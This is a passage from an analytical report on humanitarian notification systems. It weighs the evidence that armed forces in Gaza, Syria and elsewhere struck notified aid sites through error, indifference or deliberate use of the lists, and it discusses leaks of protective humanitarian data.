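The brigade knew something about the aid operation. It had called the CLA about armed men on the convoy and received a refusal that mentioned the convoy. But it did not have the part of the notification showing that the white pick-ups belonged to WCK. Binskin thought that direct contact with the aid workers would probably have cleared up the confusion. He also blamed the armed guards. WCK had not given notice of them, and the CLA said it would have refused to allow them. WCK's policy was to use unarmed guards, and Binskin could not establish how armed ones came to be there.

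WCK called the strike a direct attack and said that everybody in the Israeli military knew of its movements. One of the senior brigade officers involved had signed a letter in January calling for limits on aid to Gaza, and Binskin left that matter to Israel's military prosecutor. He concluded that the forces had not knowingly attacked WCK. The refusal at the warehouse gives his conclusion some support, since officers who wanted to hit an aid group would have had little reason to ask permission first. But it does not excuse the brigade's reading of the order, which the head of the Israeli inquiry called incorrect. The military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three.

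Direct contact of the kind Binskin recommended had existed in earlier conflicts. Jamie McGoldrick, the departing UN aid chief, told Middle East Eye that a senior UN humanitarian worked inside the Israeli military's operations room during the 2006 war in Lebanon (*Over 350 humanitarian sites and aid convoys hit in Gaza*). In Yemen, UN staff could speak to Saudi officers by video while a movement was under way. In Gaza, the UN went through Israel's civilian liaison agency and could not call the military directly in an emergency. Aid workers also could not bring in ordinary two-way radios or satellite phones, because Israel feared that Hamas would seize them.

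### Strikes on other notified sites in Gaza

Human Rights Watch (2024) identified eight Israeli strikes, including the WCK strike, on convoys or buildings whose locations aid organisations had already given to Israel. The strikes killed at least 15 people. Human Rights Watch interviewed the organisations, checked photographs and satellite images, and in one case reviewed a report by UN weapons inspectors. The New York Times also covered five of the eight strikes in *Israel's failure to hold its fire on aid groups*, and its reporters saw some of the correspondence. The evidence that Israel had the location is much stronger in some cases than in others.

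| Date | What Israeli forces hit | Evidence that Israel had the location | Israel's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Nov 2023 | MSF convoy, two killed | MSF's account of its contact with the CLA | None given to MSF |
| 9 Dec 2023 | Guest house of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees | UNRWA's statement that it sent coordinates regularly, including that day | An error |
| 8 Jan 2024 | MSF shelter, a five-year-old girl killed | MSF's statement that it sent coordinates regularly | Denied to reporters; MSF was told of collateral damage |
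| 18 Jan 2024 | Guest house of two medical charities, three injured | Text messages with an Israeli official | Six different ones, then a denial |
| 5 Feb 2024 | UNRWA food truck at an agreed holding point | UNRWA's account of the coordination | Acknowledged; new precautions promised |
| 20 Feb 2024 | MSF guest house, two killed | MSF's report that Israel reconfirmed receipt afterwards | "Terror activity" in the building |
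| 8 Mar 2024 | Home of a worker for the aid group Anera, at least three killed | Emails with Israeli officials | A Hamas member was the target |

The Anera case is the clearest candidate for a deliberate strike on a notified site. Mousa Shawwa, a logistics coordinator, lived with his family in the house that was hit. Israeli officials told Anera in October that they were processing the location in their system. Four days before the strike, Anera sent it again at the military's request. The bomb destroyed the top floor and left the closely packed neighbouring houses almost untouched. Munitions experts told The New York Times that the damage pointed to a precision bomb, so the attackers were very probably aiming at that house.

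The Israeli military said it had targeted a man who took part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. If he was at the site, he could have been a lawful target, but the question remains whether the planners weighed the harm to the families they had been told about. Anera said nobody had told it who the target was. Planners may have seen the listing and gone ahead, or they may never have looked at it. Israel's explanation is consistent with both, and only the target file could show which happened.

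Israel's explanation for the February strike on MSF's guest house, that a tank crew believed fighters were inside, also leaves unclear whether the crew knew the building was MSF's. A large MSF flag hung on the outside. Nobody warned the 64 people in the building, and MSF staff had seen no military objects nearby.

The medical charities International Rescue Committee and Medical Aid for Palestinians had an Israeli official's written assurance that their compound was safe, and British diplomats had confirmed this with Israel. After a bomb hit the perimeter wall, Israeli officials told the charities at various times that the military had not been operating in the area, that the bomb had a defective tail fin, that it had been aimed at something nearby, and that what hit the wall was a piece of aircraft fuselage. UN inspectors concluded that it was probably an American-made 1,000-pound bomb. The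 charities said that Israel was "either unable or unwilling to properly investigate". A faulty bomb aimed elsewhere could have hit the compound even if Israel had heeded the notification, so while the cause remains unsettled, this case should not count as evidence that Israel ignored the list.

In a general reply to the newspaper, Israel said it follows international law, has detailed regulations for sensitive sites, and has safeguarded thousands of humanitarian convoys. It did not answer the letter Human Rights Watch sent on 1 May, two weeks before publication.

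### Indifference

A force is indifferent if it could easily check the notifications and doesn't, or if it keeps making the same mistake without fixing the cause. A single strike is rarely enough to prove indifference. Christopher Lockyear, MSF's secretary general, said the pattern of attacks in Gaza was "either intentional or indicative of reckless incompetence", and he was right that outsiders struggle to tell the two apart.

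After the Kunduz strike, the American military changed its procedures and published the changes. In Gaza, a deputy commander told UNRWA that the naval fire on its guest house in December had been an error. Less than two months later, the navy hit an UNRWA truck waiting at a place agreed with the Israeli military. Officials then promised measures to prevent another such strike. The second incident suggests that admitting the first error had not fixed much, though it doesn't prove that the navy was indifferent, since different ships may have made different mistakes.

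The best evidence of indifference comes from Yemen. Independent experts found that field commanders in the Saudi-led coalition "routinely failed to consult" notification data before approving attacks, according to the Just Security article *Humanitarian Notification in Gaza is Broken*.

The distinction between error and indifference also matters legally. CENTCOM did not treat Kunduz as a war crime because it typically reserves that label for intentional acts. Human Rights Watch describes the threshold as deliberate or reckless conduct. By that standard, a commander who knows that a list exists and knows the risk of not checking it is in a worse legal position than one who never received it. Prosecutors would still have to show what the commander personally knew, even if they could prove that the commander's side had received the list.

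Aid groups changed their operations without waiting for a legal answer. After the naval strike on the truck, UNRWA and its partners stopped deliveries to northern Gaza for 19 days, which affected 200,000 people. WCK and Anera, which together had been providing about 300,000 meals a day, suspended work after the April strike. WCK resumed at the end of the month without any concrete assurance that Israeli procedures had changed, because it judged that the risk of people starving outweighed the risk to its staff.

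### Strikes in 2025

Later cases have the same gaps in the evidence. On 19 March 2025 a shell hit a guest house of the UN Office for Project Services in Deir al-Balah, in central Gaza, and killed a Bulgarian staff member. The UN said the parties knew the location well. The Israeli military at first denied striking the compound. In April it accepted that one of its tanks had fired, and said the troops had suspected an enemy presence and had not identified the building as a UN facility. If that is accurate, information about a notified location again failed to reach the people firing, a year after the WCK inquiry found the same fault.

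On 3 May 2025, helicopter gunships bombed the pharmacy of MSF's hospital in Old Fangak, in South Sudan, and then fired on the town. MSF said it had shared the coordinates of all its facilities there with all the warring parties. That is good evidence that MSF sent the data, but it doesn't show whether anyone passed the data to the pilots.

On 2 June 2025, an attack on a convoy of 15 World Food Programme and UNICEF trucks killed five people at Al Koma, in North Darfur, Sudan. The two agencies said that they had shared the route in advance and that the parties on the ground knew where the trucks were. The army and the Rapid Support Forces blamed each other. In October 2025, Russian drones struck trucks in a UN convoy delivering aid to Bilozerka, near the front line in Ukraine's Kherson region. The UN said the trucks were clearly marked, but markings don't show that Russia had been told the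 route, so the attack is evidence about respect for aid convoys more than about notification.

### What the count of 357 measures

Middle East Eye reported that at least 357 notified humanitarian sites and convoys in Gaza had come under fire before the WCK strike. Of these, 352 were UNRWA locations, and the outlet drew the other five from published accounts by other organisations.

The UNRWA figure almost certainly counts incidents rather than separate places. On 19 April 2024 the UN (2024) reported 360 incidents at 164 UNRWA installations, and Human Rights Watch soon afterwards cited 368 incidents at 169. That is about two incidents per affected installation, so the number of notified places hit was probably less than half of 357. At least 50 of the 360 incidents involved military use of the premises or interference with them, which is serious but different from bombing a notified shelter.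 Israel did not cause all of the incidents. UNRWA has said that both Israeli forces and Palestinian armed groups used its premises for military purposes.

Even a corrected count would leave out the notified sites that nobody hit, so it has the same limits as the counts of bombed hospitals in Syria. Just Security's article notes that no organisation collects comprehensive data even on the notified groups that are hit. It proposes a reporting portal, probably run by OCHA, where aid groups would record when and to whom they sent their coordinates, what reply they got, and what happened. The cases that become public now tend to involve large international organisations with press offices. If a small Palestinian charity is hit after sharing its coordinates, there may be no record of the attack.

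Israel's claim about convoys allows a very rough estimate of the missing number. Three of the eight strikes that Human Rights Watch documented hit convoys. If "thousands" of safe convoys means at least 2,000, the documented rate is at most about one in 670. At that rate, an aid worker who made 100 such trips would have about a 14 per cent chance of being in a convoy that came under fire. Three strikes is a minimum, since researchers could have missed others, and Israel did not say how it counted a convoy as safeguarded.

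Fixed sites appear to fare much worse than convoys, with more than 160 UNRWA installations affected in under seven months. Buildings stay in place through months of bombardment, while a convoy is exposed for a few hours, so the difference doesn't show that notification works for convoys but not for buildings.

### Evidence that notification works

In 2018 OCHA judged the Yemen system largely effective. OCHA ran the system and had an interest in its reputation, but it also dealt with the coalition and aid groups every week, so it was better placed than most outsiders to notice if notified sites were being bombed regularly.

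That judgment is hard to reconcile with the finding that field commanders routinely failed to consult the data, unless the list worked better for some kinds of attack than for others. A headquarters planning an attack days ahead has time to check the target against a list, but an officer approving a strike on something a pilot has just seen may not. In Kunduz and in the WCK case, the people firing chose the building or vehicle during the operation, when a list held at headquarters was least useful to them. If the same was true in Yemen, OCHA and the experts could both have been right. This remains a guess, because neither finding included the number of strikes that came from each kind of planning.

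Successes are hard to see because they usually leave no attack to record. An officer looks at a proposed target, finds a clinic beside it and moves the aim point, delays the strike or cancels it. The clinic's staff never learn that anyone considered attacking, and the military has reasons not to tell them. The Kunduz hospital treated more than 68,000 emergency patients over four years of war before a gunship attacked it. The no-strike list may have protected it during that time, or MSF's agreements with both sides may have, or perhaps nobody had planned to bomb that part of the city.

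The refused request outside WCK's warehouse is a rare exception. Officers asked to attack, a superior said no because of the aid convoy, and the trucks survived. Outsiders know about it only because the same officers killed seven people shortly afterwards and two governments asked why. The notification's role in the decision is also uncertain, because the drone's operators could see that these were aid trucks.

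The most informative record would be a count of strikes that officers refused, moved or delayed because a site was on a notification list. Armed forces could keep this count and publish the totals without revealing individual targets. It would depend on officers recording their reasons honestly, but it would measure what notification is supposed to achieve.

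## Whether the hospital list in Syria was used to choose targets

Syrian health workers had joined the UN's list so that Russian and Syrian aircraft would avoid their hospitals, but by 2019 many believed that the two air forces were using it to choose targets. The Independent's *Russia ‘bombed four hospitals in Syria in four hours’, report finds* (2019), which republishes a New York Times investigation, describes this belief. In August 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened an inquiry, partly to find out why aircraft kept hitting hospitals on the list.

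The accusation is that Russia received accurate coordinates, that Russian or Syrian forces then deliberately bombed the hospitals on the list, and that they used the list to choose targets or aim more accurately. Russia certainly received accurate coordinates for some hospitals, and the evidence of deliberate bombing is strong. But the attackers could have bombed the hospitals deliberately without the list if they already knew where they were, and much of the evidence suggests that they did know.

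### What Russia received

OCHA began sending locations to the US-led coalition in September 2014, when the coalition started bombing the Islamic State group in Syria. It added Russia and Turkey after they sent forces. By late 2018 the list held 778 sites, according to The Century Foundation. Many hospitals joined only in April 2018. David Lillie of the Syrian American Medical Society told the UN Security Council's *8561st meeting* (2019) that field staff had resisted for years, because local people would blame them if aircraft hit the hospital. They agreed to join after the offensive in Eastern Ghouta, where attackers hit 13 health facilities in 48 hours. By then they expected attacks whether they joined or not.

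The three-member UN Board of Inquiry checked what OCHA had sent for some of these sites. It examined six strikes from 2019 and left out a seventh, on a hospital that was neither on the list nor supported by the UN. Hamza reproduces the findings on four of the six.

| Strike (2019) | Who had the coordinates | Who the Board thought responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Rakaya clinic, 3 May | Russia, from January 2019 | Syrian government, "highly probable" |
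| Kafr Nabutha clinic, 7 May | Russia, from March 2018 | Syrian government and its allies, "plausible" |
| Nayrab refugee camp, 14 May | US-led coalition and Turkey, from April 2018 | Armed opposition groups or Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, "probable" |
| Ariha child protection centre, 28 July | Russia, from September 2018 | Syrian government and/or its allies, "highly probable" |

The Board also thought it highly probable that the government or its allies had hit a secondary school in Madiq Castle and the surgical hospital in Kafr Nabl, a town in southern Idlib, according to BBC News' *Syria War*. It did not treat any of these attributions as conclusive. It had little evidence, partly because the Syrian government never answered its requests to visit the sites (UN News, 2020). Several states had promised information, some of it from military sources, but only four sent any, according to The Moscow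 Times (2020), and what they sent was limited.

The coordinates for Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha and Ariha were accurate, and Russia had held them for three to 14 months before the strikes. OCHA had sent them only to Russia, although its procedure was to send them to the coalition and Turkey as well.

Projectiles killed 11 people in the Nayrab camp, five of them children aged 6 to 11. OCHA had not told Russia about the camp, and the Board received no sign that the armed groups nearby had ever learned of the notification. If one of those groups fired, as the Board thought probable, it neither ignored nor misused the data. The entry also covered the whole camp, which was about 600 metres from a military airport and had a strong pro-government militia presence. A tally of notified sites that came under attack would include Nayrab, although the strike is not evidence of how Russia treated the list.

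In the other three cases, the Syrian government may have dropped the bombs, but Russia had the data. Mark Lowcock, then the UN's humanitarian chief, told the UN Security Council in June 2019 that the system provided coordinates to Russia "and, through it, the Government of Syria", but nobody has shown that Russia passed on the entries for these three sites. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre criticised the Board for not trying to find out how the attackers got their information. The criticism is fair, but the Board could not enter Syria and got little help from governments, so it may not have been able to answer the question.

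### Evidence of deliberate bombing

When Russian pilots did the bombing, there is no question of who passed information to whom. According to the Times investigation, Russian aircraft bombed four hospitals in 12 hours on 5 and 6 May 2019, and all four were on the list. (The Independent's headline shortens this to four hours.) Reporters took the approximate time of each strike from witnesses, social media and the charities that supported the hospitals. They checked these times against the logs of volunteers who watch for aircraft and warn civilians, and then listened to thousands of Russian air force radio transmissions.

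The most detailed sequence concerns Nabad al Hayat, an underground trauma hospital serving about 200,000 people. At 2.32 p.m. on 5 May, a Russian ground controller read out coordinates that matched the hospital's. Six minutes later the pilot reported seeing the target, and the controller gave the code authorising the strike. At 2.40 the pilot reported releasing the weapons, and local journalists filmed three precision bombs going through the roof. Staff had evacuated three days earlier, after warnings.

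Three hours later, a doctor at Kafr Nabl Surgical Hospital counted four strikes about five minutes apart. A Russian pilot reported four releases at the same intervals, starting at the same minute. For the other two hospitals, the Times describes Russian aircraft overhead and pilots reporting releases at the times of the strikes, but no spoken coordinates. A pilot could have been bombing something else nearby, though it is hard to believe this happened four times in 12 hours. The observers who supplied the recordings insisted on anonymity, so outsiders have to trust the newspaper about the source. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, which is separate from the Board, supports part of the account. According to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm from military action, the Commission counted three strikes in an attack in Kafr Nabl at about 5.30 that afternoon and blamed pro-government forces.

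Russia's Defence Ministry replied that its aircraft had attacked a "terrorist bunker", according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Ministry Denies Report Accusing It of Bombing Syrian Hospitals* (2019). It also took dozens of journalists to a cave that the Times had identified as a hospital. The ministry therefore disputed what the place was, not whether Russian aircraft had bombed it, which is a different defence from saying that a bomb had gone astray.

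The wider record also makes it unlikely that the attacks were accidental. Human Rights Watch's *Targeting Life in Idlib* (2020) examined 46 air and ground attacks by the Syrian-Russian alliance, which damaged 12 health facilities among many other places. It found no sign of opposition fighters or weapons near any of them at the time. Most were far from the fighting, and no resident reported a warning. Physicians for Human Rights' *Russia’s Syria Deception and Distraction Strategy Hits New Low* (2019) documented 583 attacks on at least 350 health facilities between 2011 and August 2019 and attributed more than 90 per cent of them to Syrian and Russian forces.

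The attackers also seem to have singled out hospitals from among the notified sites. In the May 2019 *Briefing to the Security Council on the humanitarian situation in northwest Syria*, Lowcock (2019) said he did not know whether the recipients were using the list to target hospitals, but added, "Many deconflicted sites which are not hospitals have not been attacked." In December the Times reported a count that fits this remark. It had compiled 182 notified sites from data from five relief groups and other groups' public statements. Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of the sites since April, all of them hospitals or clinics, according to the version in Asharq Al-Awsat.

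How much that pattern proves depends on how many of the 182 sites were medical, and the article gives no breakdown. If nine in ten were, an attacker hitting 27 listed sites at random would still have about a 6 per cent chance of hitting only medical ones. If eight in ten were, the chance would be about one in 400. The child protection centre in Ariha is also an exception to the pattern, because it was on the list but was not a clinic.

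If the attackers were choosing hospitals and leaving other listed sites alone, that is good evidence that they wanted to hit hospitals. It is much weaker evidence of where they got the locations, because an air force using its own map of hospitals would produce the same pattern. If anything, the listed sites that escaped show that being on the list was not enough to get a site bombed.

### Whether the attackers needed the list

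Syrian and Russian forces were bombing hospitals long before OCHA sent Russia any coordinates. Physicians for Human Rights counted 583 attacks, 317 before Russia intervened in September 2015 and 266 after. According to The Century Foundation, about 120 attacks hit health care in Syria in 2018, and only a handful reportedly hit notified sites.

Kafr Nabl Surgical Hospital illustrates the problem with treating a strike on a listed hospital as evidence that the list was used to target it. Physicians for Human Rights says that attackers targeted the hospital 11 times between June 2014, before the notification system existed, and May 2019. Airwars records that missiles struck a hospital in the town in September 2017 and that an analysis of flights pointed to Russian aircraft. In February 2018, the Syrian Network for Human Rights' *Russian forces shelled Kafr Nobbol Surgical Hospital in Kafr Nobbol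 city* (2018) reported missile damage to the surgical hospital's building. Russian planners can hardly have learned the hospital's location from a later OCHA email.

In the first days of the 2019 offensive, too, attackers hit clinics that nobody had notified to the UN. Mohamad Katoub of the Syrian American Medical Society gave The Century Foundation a dated list of attacks and marked those that had hit notified facilities. He marked none of the first seven, from 28 April to 3 May. His marks are not perfect, because one of the seven, Rakaya, was on the UN's list.

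Some locations were public. Lillie said a third of the facilities that air strikes had targeted in the offensive dated from before the war. The Maarat National Hospital had been working in southern Idlib for years, and on 25 June Lowcock told the Council, in open session, how worried aid workers were about it. BSS, the Bangladeshi news agency, reported an attack on it on 10 July. In *Briefing to the Security Council on the humanitarian situation in Syria*, Lowcock (2019) said of another listed hospital, in Idlib city, "Everyone knows where it is." Fadi al-Dairi, who chaired an association of relief groups and whose own organisation supported 53 notified sites, also assumed Russian and Syrian forces could find hospitals without the UN's help.

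The list placed one hospital about 765 metres from its true position. Whoever bombed it in May 2019 got the correct position from another source, but this doesn't show whether the list was used to target hospitals with accurate entries.

The relief group behind that hospital had 14 of its 19 locations wrong on the list, which allows a better test than any single case. If attackers had been copying positions from the list, some bombs should have fallen on the wrong points, in fields or on other people's houses. Satellite images could show whether those 14 points suffered more damage than similar places nearby, but no published investigation appears to have made this comparison. Reporters found only cases involving real hospitals, but they were looking for bombed hospitals and had no reason to visit a crater in a field. Their findings are therefore weaker evidence against the accusation than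 they seem.

The timing of the strikes in the Board's cases is also evidence against the idea that listing triggered them. Ariha's centre had been on the list for ten months when it was hit, and the Board heard of no attacks on the town before July 2019. Kafr Nabutha's clinic had been listed for 14 months. Both strikes came only after the truce in the north-west had collapsed and the offensive had begun. However, a hostile air force could have stored the coordinates until it needed them.

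Near misses tell a little more. In Rakaya, a barrel bomb fell about 100 metres from the clinic two days before the explosion that closed it. In Ariha, a strike landed about 50 metres from the centre the day before one landed two or three metres from its door. A crew with accurate coordinates and a guided bomb should do better than 50 or 100 metres. Either the crews were aiming at something else, or they were dropping unguided weapons, for which precise coordinates make little difference. (It is tempting to see the second strike in each place as a corrected aim, but the Board was investigating the strike that did the damage, so any earlier one was bound to have missed by more.)

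#### The claim that the list sharpened the aim

Someone planning a strike who knows roughly where a hospital is may still want a more accurate location, or confirmation that a particular roof is the right one. Dr Munzer al-Khalil, head of the Idlib Health Directorate, told the Times that after the hospitals shared their coordinates, attacks on them became more frequent, "more precise" and more destructive. Al-Khalil knew the damage closely, and doctors were well placed to notice such a change.

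But several other things had changed too. Most of north-west Syria's listed hospitals joined the system in 2018, and the truce that September reduced the fighting until the following April. A comparison of 2019 with the months before it would show more bombing even if Russia had ignored the list. Russian crews may also have been using more guided bombs, and a hospital that has moved underground gives attackers a reason to use heavier ones. To attribute the change to the list, one would want to know whether bombs landed closer to the correctly listed hospitals than to the wrongly listed or unlisted ones. Al-Khalil's remark does not separate these groups.

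The strike on Nabad al Hayat hospital is the one in which the list is most likely to have helped. The hospital had recently moved to an underground complex on farmland, so no pre-war map would have shown it, and it would have been hard to recognise from the air. The Russian controller had its exact coordinates, which could have come from the UN's list, a drone, an informant, or watching ambulances. Staff had evacuated and journalists were waiting with cameras, so people in the area knew where the hospital was and expected an attack.

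The Times reported that the controller's coordinates matched the hospital's position, but it did not report comparing them with those on the form that the hospital's supporters had sent to OCHA. Even an exact match would settle little if both sets were correct. A shared mistake would be more telling, as would a shared choice of an odd reference point, such as a gate some distance from the building.

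The belief that the list was dangerous was widespread in any case. Lowcock told the Council in June 2019 that some partners felt that sharing coordinates "effectively paints a target on their backs", The Moscow Times (2019) reported. In a summary of a meeting with relief groups that month, a UN official acknowledged "a huge trust deficit". Yet when Lowcock consulted the organisations running medical facilities in Idlib, they asked OCHA to keep the system going for those who wanted it. Donors were pressing some of them to take part, so their request is an imperfect measure of what they thought, but it is still hard to reconcile with a general conviction that the list was getting their colleagues killed.

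### Comparing listed and unlisted hospitals

Of the 182 sites identified as being on the list, 27 (about 15 per cent) were damaged in roughly eight months. This does not show whether being on the list raised the risk, because there is no matching figure for hospitals that stayed off it. The 15 per cent may also be too high, because some of the 182 were identified from public statements, and a relief group is more likely to announce that a clinic was on the list after it was bombed.

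Some counts of struck facilities include unlisted ones. Katoub recorded 25 attacks between 28 April and 28 May, on 22 facilities and an ambulance driver, and marked nine of the facilities as notified. The Board's findings add Rakaya to the notified facilities and the Times investigation adds Al Amal Orthopedic Hospital, for a total of 11 of the 22. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counted 24 struck facilities over nearly the same weeks, six of them notified. By mid-September the UN human rights office had counted 54, and the World Health Organization said at least seven of them were on the list.

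Comparing the risks to listed and unlisted facilities requires knowing what share of the region's facilities were on the list. That share is uncertain, so the table below uses two assumed values, 20 and 50 per cent. In Katoub's corrected count, listed and unlisted facilities suffered equal numbers of hits, so a listed facility ran four times the risk of an unlisted one if the share was 20 per cent, and the same risk if it was 50 per cent.

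| Who counted | Struck, notified | Struck, not notified | Relative risk if 20% were listed | Relative risk if 50% were listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katoub, with the two additions | 11 | 11 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Syrian Network for Human Rights | 6 | 18 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| UN human rights office and WHO | 7 | 47 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A figure above 1 means that listed facilities were hit more often than unlisted ones. The bottom row is surely too low, since Lillie had already counted nine notified facilities under attack by late June. But even the first two rows range from a third of the risk to four times the risk. The published numbers are compatible with the list having attracted bombs, made no difference, or offered some protection.

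Even a firm figure of 4.0 would not prove that the list caused the extra attacks. According to Lillie, doctors joined because they expected their hospitals to be attacked regardless. If they were right, the hospitals that joined would have suffered most even without a list. Large hospitals may also have been more likely both to have an international supporter with the staff to fill in forms and to be targeted from the air. The same may be true of hospitals close to the front. The reverse is also possible, since the managers who feared Russia most may have been the ones who refused to share anything.

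A fairer comparison would follow the same hospital before and after it joined the list, or compare each listed hospital with an unlisted one of similar size in the same district and week. This is feasible because OCHA has the date it sent each entry. It would also require accurate dates and locations for attacks on unlisted hospitals, including those that have closed and whose staff have scattered.

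### Russia's objections and its withdrawal

Russia disputed the list's reliability and denied most of the bombing. In July 2019 its UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that the Defence Ministry had found no attack at nine of 11 facilities and that Russian forces had not caused the partial damage at the other two. At a press conference in September, he showed before-and-after photographs of buildings he said were intact (TASS, *Russia’s UN envoy demonstrates photos to prove Idlib hospitals not damaged*). Physicians for Human Rights called the evidence amateurish and said that one photograph, of a room, could have been taken anywhere. Human Rights Watch found a similar error by the Russian military. After a strike on a market in Maarat al-Numan killed 43 people, the military published images of a different market 350 metres away as evidence that nothing had happened.

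Nebenzia also said that Russian reconnaissance had found "lots of instances of deliberate disinformation" in the UN's data. He claimed that one listed hospital was an arms store and that some positions were off by as much as 10 kilometres. The Times did find wrong coordinates, including one set that placed a health centre about 240 metres from its real position, and UN officials privately admitted that a few errors had reached the recipients. But some of Nebenzia's other claims proved false, and the errors the Times traced look like careless mistakes by people with little training.

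These coordinate errors could help defend a particular strike, because a pilot who hits a clinic 240 metres from its listed position may have had no way to know it was on the list. That defence does not apply to Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha or Ariha, where the Board found the coordinates accurate.

Nebenzia's complaint also undercuts the idea that Russia relied on the list to find hospitals. Someone has to know where a hospital really is to say that its entry is 10 kilometres out. By this account, Russian forces had compared listed positions with their own reconnaissance and could tell which were wrong. A careful air force should make this check, but the same check would also give an air force that wanted to bomb hospitals a verified list of them.

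Another argument was that fighters would shelter in listed buildings because Russia had promised to spare those buildings. Nebenzia asked the journalists to imagine a fighter choosing between an empty building and a listed one as the jets came in. Any protected site carries this risk, and it existed before the list. But suspecting that fighters might use a hospital is not evidence that they have, and an attacker would still have to warn the hospital.

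Russia told OCHA on 23 June 2020 that it was leaving the system, according to a UN note quoted by Daily Sabah. This was 11 weeks after the Secretary-General published a summary of the Board's report. Nebenzia accused opposition groups and "terrorists" of abusing the system and said that the UN should give any relevant information to the Syrian authorities, according to The Algemeiner's *Russia Quits UN System Aimed at Protecting Hospitals, Aid in Syria* (2020). A few days later he said that Russian investigations had repeatedly found terrorists using listed sites as headquarters, according to Sputnik's *Moscow Exited UN Syria Deconfliction Mechanism Because Terrorists Used It* (2020). Given Moscow's public record on hospital strikes, that finding is hard to accept without the evidence.

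The withdrawal is weak evidence that the list was not a valuable source of targets for Russia, since leaving would have meant losing that source. Russia may have decided that the list, whatever it was used for, was no longer useful enough to justify the embarrassment of having received it. But a truce had stopped most of the fighting in March, and Russia kept the coordinates it already had, so it lost little by leaving even if the list had been valuable.

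### Whether the list removed deniability

By the end of 2019, relief group leaders told the Times that their one remaining hope was that having their sites on the list would prevent Russia and the Syrian government from denying knowledge of them if war crimes trials ever took place. The list could be useful for this purpose even if it was never used to choose targets. Evidence of what an attacker already knew is usually hidden in its own files, but in this case OCHA has a dated email that could serve as evidence.

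A Russian claim of ignorance is now very weak wherever the coordinates were accurate. OCHA did not consistently ask recipients to acknowledge its emails, so Russia might have been able to say that nobody had read them. Nebenzia greatly weakened that defence by describing how the Russian military had checked the entries. UN officials also repeatedly raised the attacks at the Security Council. Human Rights Watch counted at least 21 Council meetings at which allegations of unlawful attacks on schools, hospitals and other civilian objects came up, and Russian diplomats attended all of them.

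The Syrian government can more plausibly deny knowing about the hospitals, because nobody has established that Russia forwarded the list. Its ambassador made that denial harder in July 2019 by writing to the UN that armed groups had taken over 119 hospitals in Idlib, which amounted to claiming knowledge of them. Lowcock replied that one of the few hospitals the letter named had been treating patients since December 2014, with a partner that the UN was helping.

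To convict an individual, however, prosecutors would have to show what that general or pilot knew, and an email to a liaison office does not show this. They would have to trace the entry from the contact point to the planners and then to whoever approved the strike. Command responsibility makes this easier because it covers commanders who should have known about crimes by their forces and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch named ten senior Syrian and Russian officials on that basis, including Presidents Assad and Putin. The public warnings may be as useful as the list in prosecuting officials at that level, though neither may prove anything about a pilot who received coordinates over the radio.

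The list also doesn't rule out other defences. A defendant can deny that the aircraft was Russian or Syrian, a claim to check against radio recordings and flight logs. Or a defendant can admit the strike and say that the hospital had become a bunker or a headquarters, as Russian officials did. The list cannot show what was inside the building on the day, but it does show that the attacker had been told of a medical facility at that position and so had reason to check, and to warn, before firing. That notice probably matters most for cave hospitals, because an attacker could plausibly say that nothing visible from the air looked like a hospital.

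So far, none of this evidence has led to a conviction for the Idlib strikes. The Board's terms barred it from making legal findings. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *How a UN Board of Inquiry Failed to Address the Real Problem* (2020) pointed out that the Board never named Russia as responsible. At the Kafr Nabl hospital, the Board examined a July strike that the Centre attributes to Syria alone, but not the Russian strikes in May and November. Lowcock promised to pass OCHA's information about attacks to two UN investigative bodies, one of which prepares case files for prosecutors, if the people who supplied it agreed. Human Rights Watch suggested that national courts take up cases, since Russia and China had blocked a referral to the International Criminal Court.

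Russia had already received hospital locations when it left the system in 2020. Louis Charbonneau of Human Rights Watch said that if Russia thought leaving would help it escape accountability, it was "dead wrong". But for hospitals that opened or moved after June 2020, prosecutors have no dated email and must prove in some other way that Russia knew the location.

Some of the files that could settle the matter may now be accessible. Assad's government fell in December 2024, and if the Syrian air force's target folders survived, investigators could search them for traces of the UN's data. From September 2019, OCHA gave each notification a reference number. A Syrian target folder containing one of those numbers would show that Russia had passed the list on and that someone had consulted it when choosing what to bomb.

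## Protective data that reached the wrong hands

Nobody has shown that Russia forwarded the UN's hospital list to the Syrian government, and there appears to be no public record of a confirmed leak of a notification list from any other conflict. Bebbington and colleagues describe eight broad problems with notification systems, including distrust and the use of data, but leaked lists are not among them. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because anyone who secretly obtained a list would have little reason to announce it. Someone could also rebuild part of a list without a leak, as The New York Times did for Syria.

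The better-documented cases mostly involve records of people, such as refugees, aid workers and former soldiers. These records reached the wrong hands when they were stolen or accidentally exposed, when a legitimate recipient passed them on, or when someone disclosed them under pressure. Data has also reached the wrong hands through open publication, where the main example involves data about places.

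### Theft, capture and a misdirected email

The ICRC and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies run a tracing service to reconnect relatives separated by war, disaster or migration. On 9 November 2021, hackers entered the servers that held its records. ICRC (2022) reported that the records contained the names, locations and contact details of more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their families and detainees. The data came from at least 60 national societies, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022).

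The hackers got in through a known flaw in an authentication program, which the ICRC had failed to patch in time. They then disguised themselves as legitimate users and administrators, which let them reach the data even though the ICRC had encrypted it. A security contractor noticed an anomaly within 70 days, and the ICRC confirmed the breach on 18 January 2022.

The attackers had written code specifically for those servers, so the attack was targeted. The ICRC could not identify them. It presumed that they had copied the records, but it received no ransom demand and, as of June 2022, knew of no publication or sale. No harm to a listed person has come to light, but a government could use the records to find an exile's family without publishing anything, and the family might never learn how it was found.

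States have since reaffirmed, in a Red Cross conference resolution, that the law protects humanitarian work against digital attacks. In *The ICT resolution of the 34th International Conference*, Rodenhauser describes the resolution as a first step. This protection is hard to enforce when nobody can identify the attacker.

The Taliban acquired data by taking over Afghanistan. In August 2021 The Intercept reported that they had seized American handheld devices that identify people by their irises, fingerprints and faces. MIT Technology Review argued that the Afghan government's own databases were a greater danger. One payroll system held about half a million records on soldiers and police, with at least 40 pieces of information on each person. It was meant to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist.

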